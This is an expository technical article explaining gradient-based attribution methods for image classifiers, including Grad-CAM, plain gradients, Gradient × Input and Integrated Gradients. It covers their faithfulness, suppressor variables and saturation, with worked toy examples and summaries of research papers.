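# Gradient-based attribution for image classifiers: Grad-CAM and what a gradient says about feature importance

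## How a classifier makes a prediction, and why its gradient comes afterwards

Gradient-based attribution methods aim to explain how an image classifier arrived at its answer for a particular picture. A classifier is a program that takes an image and computes a score for each category it covers, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer". After the classifier has computed the scores, these methods calculate how much one of them would change if the pixels, or some quantities inside the program, were slightly different, and draw the result over the picture as a heatmap. The best known method is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) presented it as a way to produce "visual explanations" for existing networks without rebuilding or retraining them.

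A typical use of a heatmap is to check whether a network that labels a photograph "cat" relied on the cat or on the sofa underneath it. How well a heatmap can answer this depends on what a gradient measures, and on the fact that the gradient is computed only after the classifier has made its prediction.

### From pixels to scores

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, a grey pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour pixel is three such numbers, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical size for classifiers, is therefore 150,528 numbers.

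Most of the classifiers that people explain with Grad-CAM are convolutional neural networks. Their basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights, say three by three. On a colour image, a three-by-three filter has 27 weights, nine for each colour channel. The network moves the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the values in the patch by the corresponding weights, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. This gives one number per position, and the numbers form a grid called a feature map. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image, and the feature map shows where.

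Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, shows the benefit with a toy experiment. He trained a convolutional network and a network with a separate weight for every pixel to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of a small image, then tested them on shapes near the corners. Both networks got every training image right, but on the test images the convolutional network scored 100% and the other scored 73.3%.

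The filter's response then passes through a nonlinear unit, usually a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(u) = max(0, u). A unit is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. Without such units, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, usually with steps in between that shrink the maps, so the last feature maps are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, they measure 14 by 14 cells, and each cell summarises a sizeable region of the image. The final layers combine these maps into one number for each class, called the score or logit. The computation from image to scores is called the forward pass.

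A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the second score fell to 0, the first class's probability would rise to 0.94, even though its own score stayed at 4. Each probability therefore depends on the evidence for the other classes as well as its own. Selvaraju and colleagues differentiate the score that goes into the softmax, not the probability that comes out.

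### Gradients, attributions and two standards for an explanation

A partial derivative measures how fast an output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. If a score rises by 0.02 when one pixel value rises by 0.01, the derivative is about 2; the exact value is the limit of that ratio as the step approaches zero. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives of one output. For the picture above, it has 150,528 entries, one for every number in the image, so it has the same shape as the image and can be displayed as one.

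An attribution assigns each input feature a number meant to express how much that feature mattered. The gradient is a candidate attribution, and the literature has two standards for judging it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes them: an explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

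An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions. The explanations would be useful even though all of them were false. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. People who could tell by looking whether a heatmap was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the heatmap. With photographs, it is easy to mistake plausibility for faithfulness, because a viewer who approves of a heatmap that covers the cat is judging it by where the cat is rather than by how the model made its prediction.

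### A network small enough to work by hand

The relation between prediction and gradient is easiest to see in a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two ReLU units and a single score:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 2)

score = 2·h1 + 3·h2

With the input (3, 1), the first unit receives 3 − 1 = 2 and is on. The second receives 1 − 2 = −1 and is off. The score is 2·2 + 3·0 = 4. With the input (3, 4), the first unit receives −1 and is off, the second receives 2 and is on, and the score is 6.

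The derivatives follow from the chain rule. Along any path from an input to the score, multiply the derivatives of the steps; if there are several paths, add the products. A ReLU that is on has a derivative of 1 and lets the product through. A ReLU that is off has a derivative of 0 and blocks it. The input x2 has two paths to the score, one through each unit, and which of them is open depends on the input. Software does this sum from the score backwards, in what is called the backward pass:

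| Step | Input (3, 1) | Input (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: x1 − x2 | 2 | −1 |
| Forward: h1 | 2 (on) | 0 (off) |
| Forward: x2 − 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Forward: h2 | 0 (off) | 2 (on) |
| Forward: score | 4 | 6 |
| Backward: derivative with respect to h1 | 2 | 2 |
| Backward: derivative with respect to h2 | 3 | 3 |
| Backward: derivative with respect to x1 − x2 | 2 | 0 |
| Backward: derivative with respect to x2 − 2 | 0 | 3 |
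| Backward: derivative with respect to x1 | 2 | 0 |
| Backward: derivative with respect to x2 | −2 | 3 |

The gradient is (2, −2) at the first input and (0, 3) at the second. Increasing x1 by 0.1 at the first input, to (3.1, 1), raises the score by 0.2 to 4.2, which matches the derivative of 2. The weights are the same in both columns, so the derivative for x1 differs between the two inputs, 2 at the first and 0 at the second, only because the input changed.

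### Why the gradient has to wait

Before computing a gradient, the user must choose which score to differentiate. The toy network has one score, but a classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand, each with its own gradient. In Grad-CAM, the user runs the image through the network, picks a class, sets the starting signal to 1 for that class and 0 for all others, and sends this signal back to the feature maps. According to its *Introduction*, pytorch-grad-cam, a widely used software library for the method, uses the highest-scoring class if the user doesn't name one. That class is known only after the forward pass. But a user can also ask about "tiger cat" regardless of what the network predicts, so the choice of class doesn't by itself require the gradient to come after the prediction.

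The ReLU units do dictate it. One can write down a formula for the toy network's derivative with respect to x2 without seeing any input: it is −2 if x1 is greater than x2, plus 3 if x2 is greater than 2. But to get a number out of the formula at (3, 4), one has to compute x1 − x2 and x2 − 2 and look at their signs, and that is the forward pass over again. Two units allow four combinations of on and off. A hundred units allow up to 2 to the power of 100, and in a deep network the state of a late unit depends on the values that earlier units have passed on. (Strictly, the gradient could do without the last addition. Given the two signs, (0, 3) follows whether or not anyone adds up the 6.)

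Software therefore keeps a record as it runs the network. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard technique, reverse mode, in two phases. The program first runs forward, computing the intermediate values and recording which depends on which. It then computes derivatives from the output back to the inputs. *Autograd mechanics*, part of the documentation for the common programming framework PyTorch, gives the same order and uses squaring as an example. The derivative of x squared is 2x, so a squaring step has to store x during the forward phase to compute the derivative later.

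The first two backward rows in the table are just the weights 2 and 3, but the other four depend on which units the forward pass switched on. No forward row depends on a backward row, so the scores would still be 4 and 6 without the lower half of the table. In PyTorch's "inference mode", a classifier makes predictions without computing any gradients. This mode skips the record-keeping to save time, and PyTorch's documentation recommends trying it for work such as model evaluation.

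Training also uses gradients, which can cause confusion. It adjusts the weights using derivatives of an error measure with respect to those weights, computed on the training images before the network is given the photograph in question. Even in training, the prediction must be computed before the gradient. For a single unit with two classes, Birchfield derives that the gradient of the error with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the correct label. An attribution method uses the same differentiation procedure, but holds the weights fixed and computes derivatives with respect to the image.

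### Derivatives that travel forward

Forward mode, an alternative to reverse mode that Baydin and colleagues also describe, computes each value's derivative together with the value. To differentiate with respect to x1 at the input (3, 1), we write each number as a pair of value and derivative, so x1 starts as (3, 1) and x2 as (1, 0). The first unit's input is then (2, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The second unit's input is (−1, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0). The score is (4, 2), which gives the prediction and its derivative at the same time. A second run, for x2, starts from (3, 0) and (1, 1) and gives (4, −2).

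So the gradient need not be computed after the prediction, but the prediction doesn't use it. The first number in each pair depends only on other first numbers, while the second depends on both first and second numbers. A program that left out the derivatives would still get 4.

Forward mode is too slow for heatmaps because it needs one run for every input, or 150,528 runs for the colour picture, where reverse mode needs a single backward pass. Reverse mode is faster even on small problems. Baydin and colleagues timed the methods on a function from thermodynamics with 50 variables. Compared with evaluating the function itself, computing the gradient took about twice as long in reverse mode, nearly eight times as long in forward mode, and almost 29 times as long by the crude method of nudging each variable in turn.

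### What the forward pass has already fixed

In a ReLU network, the forward pass fully determines the gradient, even though the gradient is computed afterwards. When the toy network's first unit is on and its second is off, the network computes 2·x1 − 2·x2. When only the second is on, it computes 3·x2 − 6. When both are on, as at (5, 3), it computes 2·x1 + x2 − 6, and when both are off, it outputs zero. The gradient lists the coefficients of x1 and x2 in whichever formula applied. This is the best argument for taking the gradient seriously as an explanation, because those coefficients are the rates at which the network converted this particular input into its score.

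Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, state the connection as an exact identity. Suppose first that a ReLU network has no biases. Doubling the input then doubles the score, and in general multiplying the input by any positive k multiplies the score by k. Differentiate both sides of that statement with respect to k, set k to 1, and the result is that the score equals the sum of each input times its derivative. (The products are an attribution method in their own right, under the name Gradient × Input.) Biases spoil the scaling, but one can treat each bias as an extra input, which gives the general rule:

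score = sum of (derivative × input) + sum of (derivative with respect to each bias × that bias)

The toy network has one bias, the −2 inside h2. At (3, 1), the inputs contribute 2·3 + (−2)·1 = 4. Unit h2 is off, so the bias adds 0 and the total is 4. At (3, 4), the inputs contribute 0·3 + 3·4 = 12. Unit h2 is on and the derivative with respect to the bias is 3, so the bias adds 3·(−2) = −6. The total is 6, which matches the network's output.

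In the second case the bias cancels half of the inputs' contribution, but the input gradient (0, 3) does not reflect this. The gradient would be the same if the network's formula at that point were 3·x2 + 100. Input gradients leave out the biases in large networks too. Srinivas and Fleuret count the constants from batch normalisation as biases. Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network using averages from training, and they observed that in practical networks its constants are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

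The formula also holds only as long as no unit switches on or off. At (3, 1) the derivative with respect to x2 is −2, so a small increase in x2 lowers the score. As x2 increases further, the score falls from 4 to 2 until the second unit switches on at x2 = 2, then rises to 6 at x2 = 4. The derivative is correct at (3, 1), but a reader who took it to mean that x2 counts against the class would wrongly expect raising x2 from 1 to 4 to lower the score.

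### "Post-hoc" or "in-hoc"

Most researchers classify gradient methods as post-hoc explanation. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) defines a post-hoc explanation as one computed from a model after training, and gives gradient-based importance as a common example. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), a chapter for a university course, likewise treats Grad-CAM as part of the extra analysis that networks require because they aren't designed to be interpretable. By contrast, the decision steps of an intrinsically interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, are themselves the explanation.

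Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, classify explanation methods differently. They add an "in-hoc" class between the other two, for methods that interpret a model's gradients at the time of the prediction or change its training to obtain extra information, and they give Grad-CAM as the example. They keep "post-hoc" for methods that fit a separate explainer to the model after the decision, such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate the importance of features from the model's outputs on many altered inputs. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2024) kept this scheme in the journal version and remarked that in-hoc methods need a specific architecture or access to the model's weights.

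The extra label "in-hoc" has some justification. Grad-CAM reads values from inside the network, while LIME can treat the network as a black box. Grad-CAM also needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, while Swamy and colleagues put the running time of LIME and SHAP in the tens of minutes. But "in-hoc" suggests that the gradient takes part in the decision, and the arithmetic above rules that out. Both sides agree that the gradient comes after the prediction. Grad-CAM is post-hoc by the more common definition, which has the advantage of not suggesting anything false about the forward pass.

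### A late explanation can still be a true one

No part of the prediction depends on the heatmap, so the heatmap is not among its causes. It may still be accurate or inaccurate, like a coroner's report written after a death.

An explanation is not necessarily faithful just because it is part of the forward pass, the computation that produces the prediction. Some heatmaps are part of that computation, including the map in class activation mapping, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises. So are attention weights, which some language networks use to combine information from different words. For a time, many researchers treated these weights as a ready-made explanation, but several groups then found reasons for doubt. Madsen and colleagues point out that earlier layers may have mixed the words together before the weights apply, so a large weight at one word's position need not mean that this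 word mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude more generally that a method claimed to be "inherently interpretable" has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc method.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass them perfectly, and they call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". An explanation is simpler than the model, so it must lose something, as (0, 3) loses the −6. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. For heatmaps, the obvious test is to erase the parts that the map marks as important and see whether the decision changes.

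Another kind of test uses a network built to rely on a known feature. Birchfield trained a small network to separate cats from cars after putting a white square, five pixels wide, in the top left corner of every car picture. The network learned to rely on the square, classifying 98% of test images correctly when the cars had it and 63% when they did not. On marked images, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap always fell inside the square, and the brightest point of the plain pixel gradient did so 96% of the time. For a second network, trained without the square, neither point ever fell inside it.

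On clean images, where that corner held only ordinary background, the first network's Grad-CAM peak still fell there 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the pixel gradient. Birchfield thinks the network depended on that spot whether or not it held a square, and the collapse in accuracy supports his interpretation. If he is right, these heatmaps were faithful to the network but highly implausible, and a viewer who didn't know about the planted square would probably have dismissed them as noise.

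## The first gradient maps and the several meanings of a partial derivative

Researchers used gradients as explanations before Grad-CAM existed. In the 2000s, most tools for identifying the features a classifier relied on gave a single ranking for the whole data set. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, wanted a separate explanation for each data point. They illustrated the difference with a classifier that separates points inside a right-angled triangle from points outside it. Over all the points, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are equally important. Near a vertical edge, though, only the horizontal coordinate matters, because a small step up or down does not cross that edge.

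### Explanation vectors

For a problem with two classes, let p(x) be the probability that the model assigns to the positive class when the input is x. Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation vector of an input x0 as the gradient of that probability:

η(x0) = ∇p(x) at x = x0

Each entry is positive if slightly increasing the feature would raise the probability and negative if it would lower it, and its absolute value gives the strength of the effect. The vector points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest. With more than two classes, the differentiated quantity is the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class, so the vector points away from the prediction.

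Some classifiers output only a label, which has no useful derivative. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth substitute, which estimates the probability of each class from the labels the classifier gives to nearby points, and differentiated it. They tried this on a classifier that distinguished handwritten twos from eights in 16-by-16-pixel images. The substitute disagreed with the classifier on 2% of the test images. To see what a gradient vector meant, they changed each digit in equal steps along it. Some twos gained the missing strokes and turned into eights, but some eights never became twos.

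They also applied the method to chemistry, using 6,512 compounds with known results on a standard test for causing mutations. They described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained a model on 2,000 compounds, and computed gradients for the other 4,512. Then they ranked the substructures by average gradient. Nine of the ten that chemists knew to promote mutations came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five that counteract mutations had a mean rank of 138. Epoxides, one of the harmful groups, usually raised the predicted probability, but in steroids their gradients were almost all just below zero. This matches a 1983 report by chemists that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides.

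### Gradient maps of photographs

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They differentiated the score of a class, where Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated a probability. Their case for treating the result as importance starts from a linear classifier, in which each pixel value x has a weight w:

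score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b

Here, they argue, the size of a pixel's weight defines how important the pixel is for the class. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image I0 a linear function approximates it:

score(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of the score at I0

This is the first-order Taylor expansion. For a ReLU network, it is the linear formula that applies at I0, such as 2·x1 − 2·x2 for the toy network at (3, 1).

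In a colour image, each pixel has three derivatives, one for each channel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, so a pixel with derivatives of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue gets the value 0.7. They also interpreted the brightest pixels in the map as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

They tested this expectation in a 2013 contest in which programs had to draw a box around the object in each photograph. Their program took the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as a sample of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background's, and a segmentation algorithm filled in the rest. It missed on 46.4% of the test images. The winning program, which had learned from hand-drawn boxes, missed on 29.9%, but their own fully supervised entry from the year before had missed on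 50%. The maps therefore carry information about where objects are, although the segmentation step also tidied them up, since raw maps tend to look speckled. The contest didn't test whether the network based its decision on those pixels, because it compared the boxes only with the photographs.

### Five readings of one number

Simonyan and colleagues moved from "weight" to "importance" in a single sentence, and most readers would follow them without noticing. But importance has no agreed meaning here. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a review of the field, concede that the concept lacks a rigorous mathematical definition. People who see a large partial derivative have taken it to mean at least five things:

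- **Sensitivity:** a tiny change in the feature would change the score a lot.
- **Direction:** to change the score, alter this feature.
- **Contribution:** much of the present score is due to this feature.
- **Removal:** without this feature, the score would be very different.
- **Association:** in the data, this feature goes together with the class.

Only sensitivity follows from the definition of a derivative. The others can fail in functions simple enough to check by hand.

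A gradient can first be read as a direction in which to change the image. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the score is 5·x1 + x2, then at the input (1, 0.2) the derivative for x1 is five times the derivative for x2. But x1 is already white, so the only way to raise the score is to brighten x2, which can add at most 0.8. Even when the pixels have room to change, the gradient gives the best direction only at the starting point. Baehrens and colleagues kept to the original direction for all their steps, which may be one reason why some of their eights never changed class. They themselves suspected that those eights lay deep inside the cluster of eights.

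A feature can have a large derivative but contribute little to the score. Suppose the score is 10·x1 + x2 and the input is (0.1, 5). The derivatives are 10 and 1, but x1 contributes only 1 to the score of 6, while x2 contributes 5. To get contributions from derivatives, one has to multiply each derivative by the value of its feature, or more generally by the feature's distance from some reference value, as *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls attributions "local" if they describe the response to tiny changes and "global" if they describe a feature's effect compared with a baseline.

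Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a map with one number per input cannot, in general, both depend only on the model's local linear formula and account for the whole score. For example, a linear model with a thousand inputs has 1,001 parameters, a weight for each input and a bias, but the map has only a thousand numbers to represent them.

The effect of removing a feature differs from both the score's sensitivity to it and its contribution. Suppose the score is max(x1, x2), the larger of two values. Many image networks apply this operation to neighbouring cells of a feature map. At (3, 2.9) the score is 3, and the derivatives are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives a contribution of 3 for x1, which is the entire score, and 0 for x2. But removing x1 by setting it to zero lowers the score by only 0.1, to 2.9, because x2 is then the larger value.

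It is also unclear what removing a pixel means, because a network needs a value at every position and black is also a value. Wang and colleagues warn that removal introduces noise. When the score falls, it is hard to separate the effect of losing the feature from the effect of the replacement.

### Units, signs and single pixels

A derivative also depends on the units of the feature. Suppose a medical risk model computes 0.05·age + 2·height, with age in years and height in metres. The derivative for height is 40 times the derivative for age. If the clinic records height in centimetres instead, the model becomes 0.05·age + 0.02·height, which gives the same predictions, but age now has the larger derivative. The direction of steepest ascent also changes, from almost entirely increasing height to mostly increasing age.

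Multiplying the derivative by the feature's value removes the dependence on the size of the unit, since 2 times 1.8 metres and 0.02 times 180 centimetres both give 3.6. But the product still depends on where the scale has its zero. If a model takes temperature in kelvins instead of degrees Celsius, the derivative stays the same, but a reading of 20 becomes 293, so the product grows almost fifteenfold.

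This problem is milder for images because all pixels normally share a unit. Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every derivative by 255 and leaves the map looking the same. But if a program scales the colour channels differently, the maximum over channels can come from a different channel. Baehrens and colleagues divided each chemical feature by its spread in the training data, so that a derivative expressed the effect of a typical variation instead of one more unit.

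The sign of a derivative is also easy to misread, because a negative derivative can come from a pixel that supports the class. Suppose a network scores a digit "1", drawn in black ink on white paper, as 5 − 4·x, where x is the brightness of a pixel in the middle of the stroke. The pixel is black, so x is 0 and the score is 5. The derivative is −4 because brightening the pixel would lower the score, so its darkness is what keeps the score high. Taking the absolute value gives the pixel a 4 and makes it show up in the map, which is a good reason for Simonyan and colleagues' choice. But a viewer can then no longer tell whether brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the score. In the toy network at (3, 1), the derivatives 2 and −2 would look identical.

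Finally, a partial derivative describes a change in one feature while all the others stay fixed, and photographs rarely vary like that. Neighbouring pixels in a smooth patch have nearly the same brightness. Let x1 and x2 be two such neighbours, and let the score be x1 + 100·(x1 − x2). The derivatives are 101 and −100, which suggest that the network is very sensitive to this patch. But if stronger light brightens both pixels by 0.1, the score rises by only 0.1. To see the large effect, one has to brighten x1 alone, which produces an image with an isolated bright dot, unlike the images the network is supposed to classify. Both derivatives are correct, but they describe changes that make the image unlike a natural one.

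### A feature that helps without being informative

The association reading fails in a more surprising way. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, were concerned with scientists who train a classifier on brain recordings and then look at its weights to find out which brain regions take part in a task. They imagine two measurement channels. One picks up the brain signal of interest mixed with a disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The other picks up only the disturbance:

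x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The best classifier subtracts one from the other, and its output x1 − x2 recovers the signal perfectly. Four measurements are enough to see how this works:

| Signal | Noise | x1 | x2 | Output x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so by absolute value the two channels are equally important. But x2 alone can't distinguish the signals, because it takes each of its values, 2 and −3, once with each signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It is independent of the target but, as *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) explains, becomes dependent on it given x1. If x1 is 1, for example, an x2 of 2 means the signal is −1.

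In another example from the neuroimaging paper, the less informative channel even gets the larger weight. The two classes differ only in their average value of x1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The class label has a correlation of 0.83 with x1 and 0.04 with x2. The best linear combination raises this to 0.92 by giving x2 twice the weight of x1. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

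Deleting features instead of differentiating does not help. If x2 is set to zero in the table, the output becomes x1, whose sign matches the signal in only two of the four rows. If x1 is set to zero, the output becomes −x2, whose sign also matches in two rows. Judged by the loss of accuracy, the two features again appear equally important. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a version with random noise and found that the gradient and two kinds of removal test all credit the suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. This is a problem for the erasure test of faithfulness, because an explanation that highlights x2 would pass.

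The neuroimaging paper's remedy is to measure how strongly each feature varies together with the output, rather than how strongly the output depends on the feature. Because the output in the table averages zero, each feature's covariance with it is the average of feature times output. This is (3 − 1 − 2 + 4)/4 = 1 for x1 and (2 − 2 − 3 + 3)/4 = 0 for x2. The resulting "activation pattern" (1, 0) correctly places the signal in x1 alone.

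Brain researchers use this correction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, applies it to a model that predicts behaviour from connections between brain regions. The original version covers only linear models and gives one explanation for a whole data set. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to non-linear models and single inputs by correcting a local linear approximation, and reports fewer false highlights on a benchmark with known answers.

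### Right about the model, wrong about the data

Defenders of gradients can reasonably reply that the gradient is correct about the model, and that the mistake is to read it as a statement about brains. The model computes x1 − x2, so increasing x2 by 1 in the input file while holding x1 fixed lowers the output by 1, as the derivative predicts.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that explanations true to the model and explanations true to the data each have their uses. It studies Shapley values, which credit a feature with its average effect on the output as features become known one by one. Shapley values depend on how one fills in the features that are still unknown. Drawing these features independently of the known ones keeps the explanation true to the model but creates what earlier critics called "impossible data points", while drawing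 them to fit the known ones keeps the explanation true to the data.

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They let hypothetical applicants reset up to ten features to the average value, starting with the feature the explanation ranked highest. Following the model-based explanations lowered the predicted risk far more. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the data-based explanations found more of the 40. However, in a mortality model that did not use body mass index as an input, the data-based method still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with features the model did use.

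So the reply works for a rejected borrower who wants to know what would change the bank's decision, but it is less convincing for many other uses. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, grant that most attribution methods aim only to find the features a model uses, but they question what it means to "use" a feature. In the two-channel example, the output always equals the signal, so it is statistically independent of x2. If the heart beats harder, x1 and x2 rise together and the output doesn't change. The effect that the derivative describes appears only if someone changes x2 alone, which creates a measurement that the recording equipment would not produce.

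They also give the example of a hiring model that puts a large weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be exploiting a difference between the sexes, or it may be subtracting the influence of sex from another feature to make its output independent of sex. An auditor would object to the first and might welcome the second, but the weight looks the same in both cases.

Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather could act as suppressors in photographs. A network might compare the brightness of a cat with the brightness of the sofa underneath to correct for a dim room. The sofa's pixels would then have large derivatives, and a heatmap would correctly show that they affect the output, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude that the network had mistaken sofas for evidence of cats. Nobody knows how often this happens. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor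 variables* calls the practical effect hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data for each application.

### A test on a system with known equations

For most trained networks there is no independent record of how the output *should* depend on the inputs. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, got around this by training a network to imitate a system whose equations are fully known. They chose the Lorenz-63 system, a much simplified model of convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 and that became the standard example of chaos. Its state consists of three numbers, which change over time as follows:

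dx/dt = 10·(y − x)

dy/dt = x·(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = x·y − (8/3)·z

The state circles one of two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and now and then crosses to the other. A small disturbance usually makes little difference to the near future while the state is on a lobe, but between the lobes it can determine which side the state ends up on.

Higgs and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead from the current state. Its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in test data. They then applied seven explanation methods to the network and computed matching references from the equations alone. The basic reference is the true derivative of the future state with respect to the current state. Multiplying that derivative by the current state gives a reference for methods like Gradient × Input. Averaging the derivative along a path from a baseline state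 gives a reference for methods that compare the input with a baseline.

The seven methods fell into three families, each suited to a different question:

| Family | Methods | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Plain gradient | How would the forecast respond to a slight change in this input? |
| Attribution with a built-in reference | Gradient × Input; three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output backwards among the units of each layer | How much does this input contribute, relative to a reference that the method fixes? |
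| Attribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values | How much of the difference from the baseline's forecast is due to this input? |

The plain gradient and Gradient × Input can give very different results in the region between the lobes. The plain gradient is largest there, since a slight change in x or y can send the state to the other lobe. But x and y are close to zero there, so Gradient × Input assigns them very little attribution. Both results are correct, because the forecast is highly sensitive to x and y even though their present values, measured from zero, contribute almost nothing to it.

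Across 500 states, the plain gradient had almost no correlation with the methods in the Gradient × Input family (between −0.08 and 0.02). When Higgs and colleagues ignored the signs, the correlation rose to as much as 0.35, so much of the disagreement was about the direction of an effect. Except for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation that counts only positive contributions, the sizes of each method's attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for its own family and at 0.19 to 0.33 with the other family's reference.

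The methods group this neatly partly because each reference uses the same formula as the methods it is meant to match, with the true derivative in place of the network's. The grouping therefore doesn't show which family is best. It does support a point that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes about the frequent complaint that explanation methods contradict one another. Plain gradients and Shapley-based methods compute different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) goes further and says that plain gradients are not attributions "in the classical sense", because they do not divide the output among the features.

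Less predictably, the network's explanations agreed least with the physical references on the lobes, where its forecasts were best, and agreed better in the unstable region, where its forecasts were somewhat worse. Higgs and colleagues explain this by how errors grow. On a lobe, small errors stay small, so a network can have the wrong derivatives and still forecast well. In the unstable region small errors grow, so a network needs more accurate derivatives to forecast well.

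The plain gradient method cannot cause the mismatch, because the backward pass computes the network's own derivative exactly. Any departure from the true derivative is therefore an error in what the network learned. Lorenz-63 has only three variables and the study used one small network, but Higgs and colleagues cite similar comparisons for full-scale weather models. In one, a network's derivatives were numerically exact but overstated the effect of moisture tenfold relative to a conventional physical model. In another, on a cyclone in the Bay of Biscay, the derivatives of a learned model and a physical one highlighted the same narrow band of moist air.

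## A feature whose derivative is nearly zero: Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients

Even when a network has learned the right function, the derivative can be close to zero for a feature that accounts for the entire prediction. Consider a model with one input and the score

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x)

| x | Score | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 1.839 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.410 |
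| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 |

Raising x from 0 to 1 adds 0.993 to the score, but the derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the score has almost reached its ceiling. Researchers call this flattening saturation. Such a feature would be almost invisible in a heatmap of derivatives.

### A camera and its background

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. When they differentiated this probability with respect to the pixels, most of the large derivatives were to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network relied on those areas, they blacked them out and ran the picture again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and most of the high-gradient pixels in the altered picture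 were still outside the camera.

They then took thirty random photographs and multiplied all the pixel values in each by factors ranging from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). As the factor increased, the probability of the predicted class rose and then levelled off, usually by the time the factor reached about 0.2. Softmax flattens probabilities near 1, but the scores before the softmax also levelled off, as did the activations in the middle layers. In very dark versions of the camera picture, the derivatives were much larger and the most important pixels were on the camera.

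Some of this flatness is desirable. A good classifier should recognize a camera in dim or bright light, so its score should hardly change as the picture brightens. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the derivatives of important features shrink only after the network has learned those features well. If so, saturation results from successful training, and better classifiers will still have it.

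### Multiplying by the input, or averaging along the way

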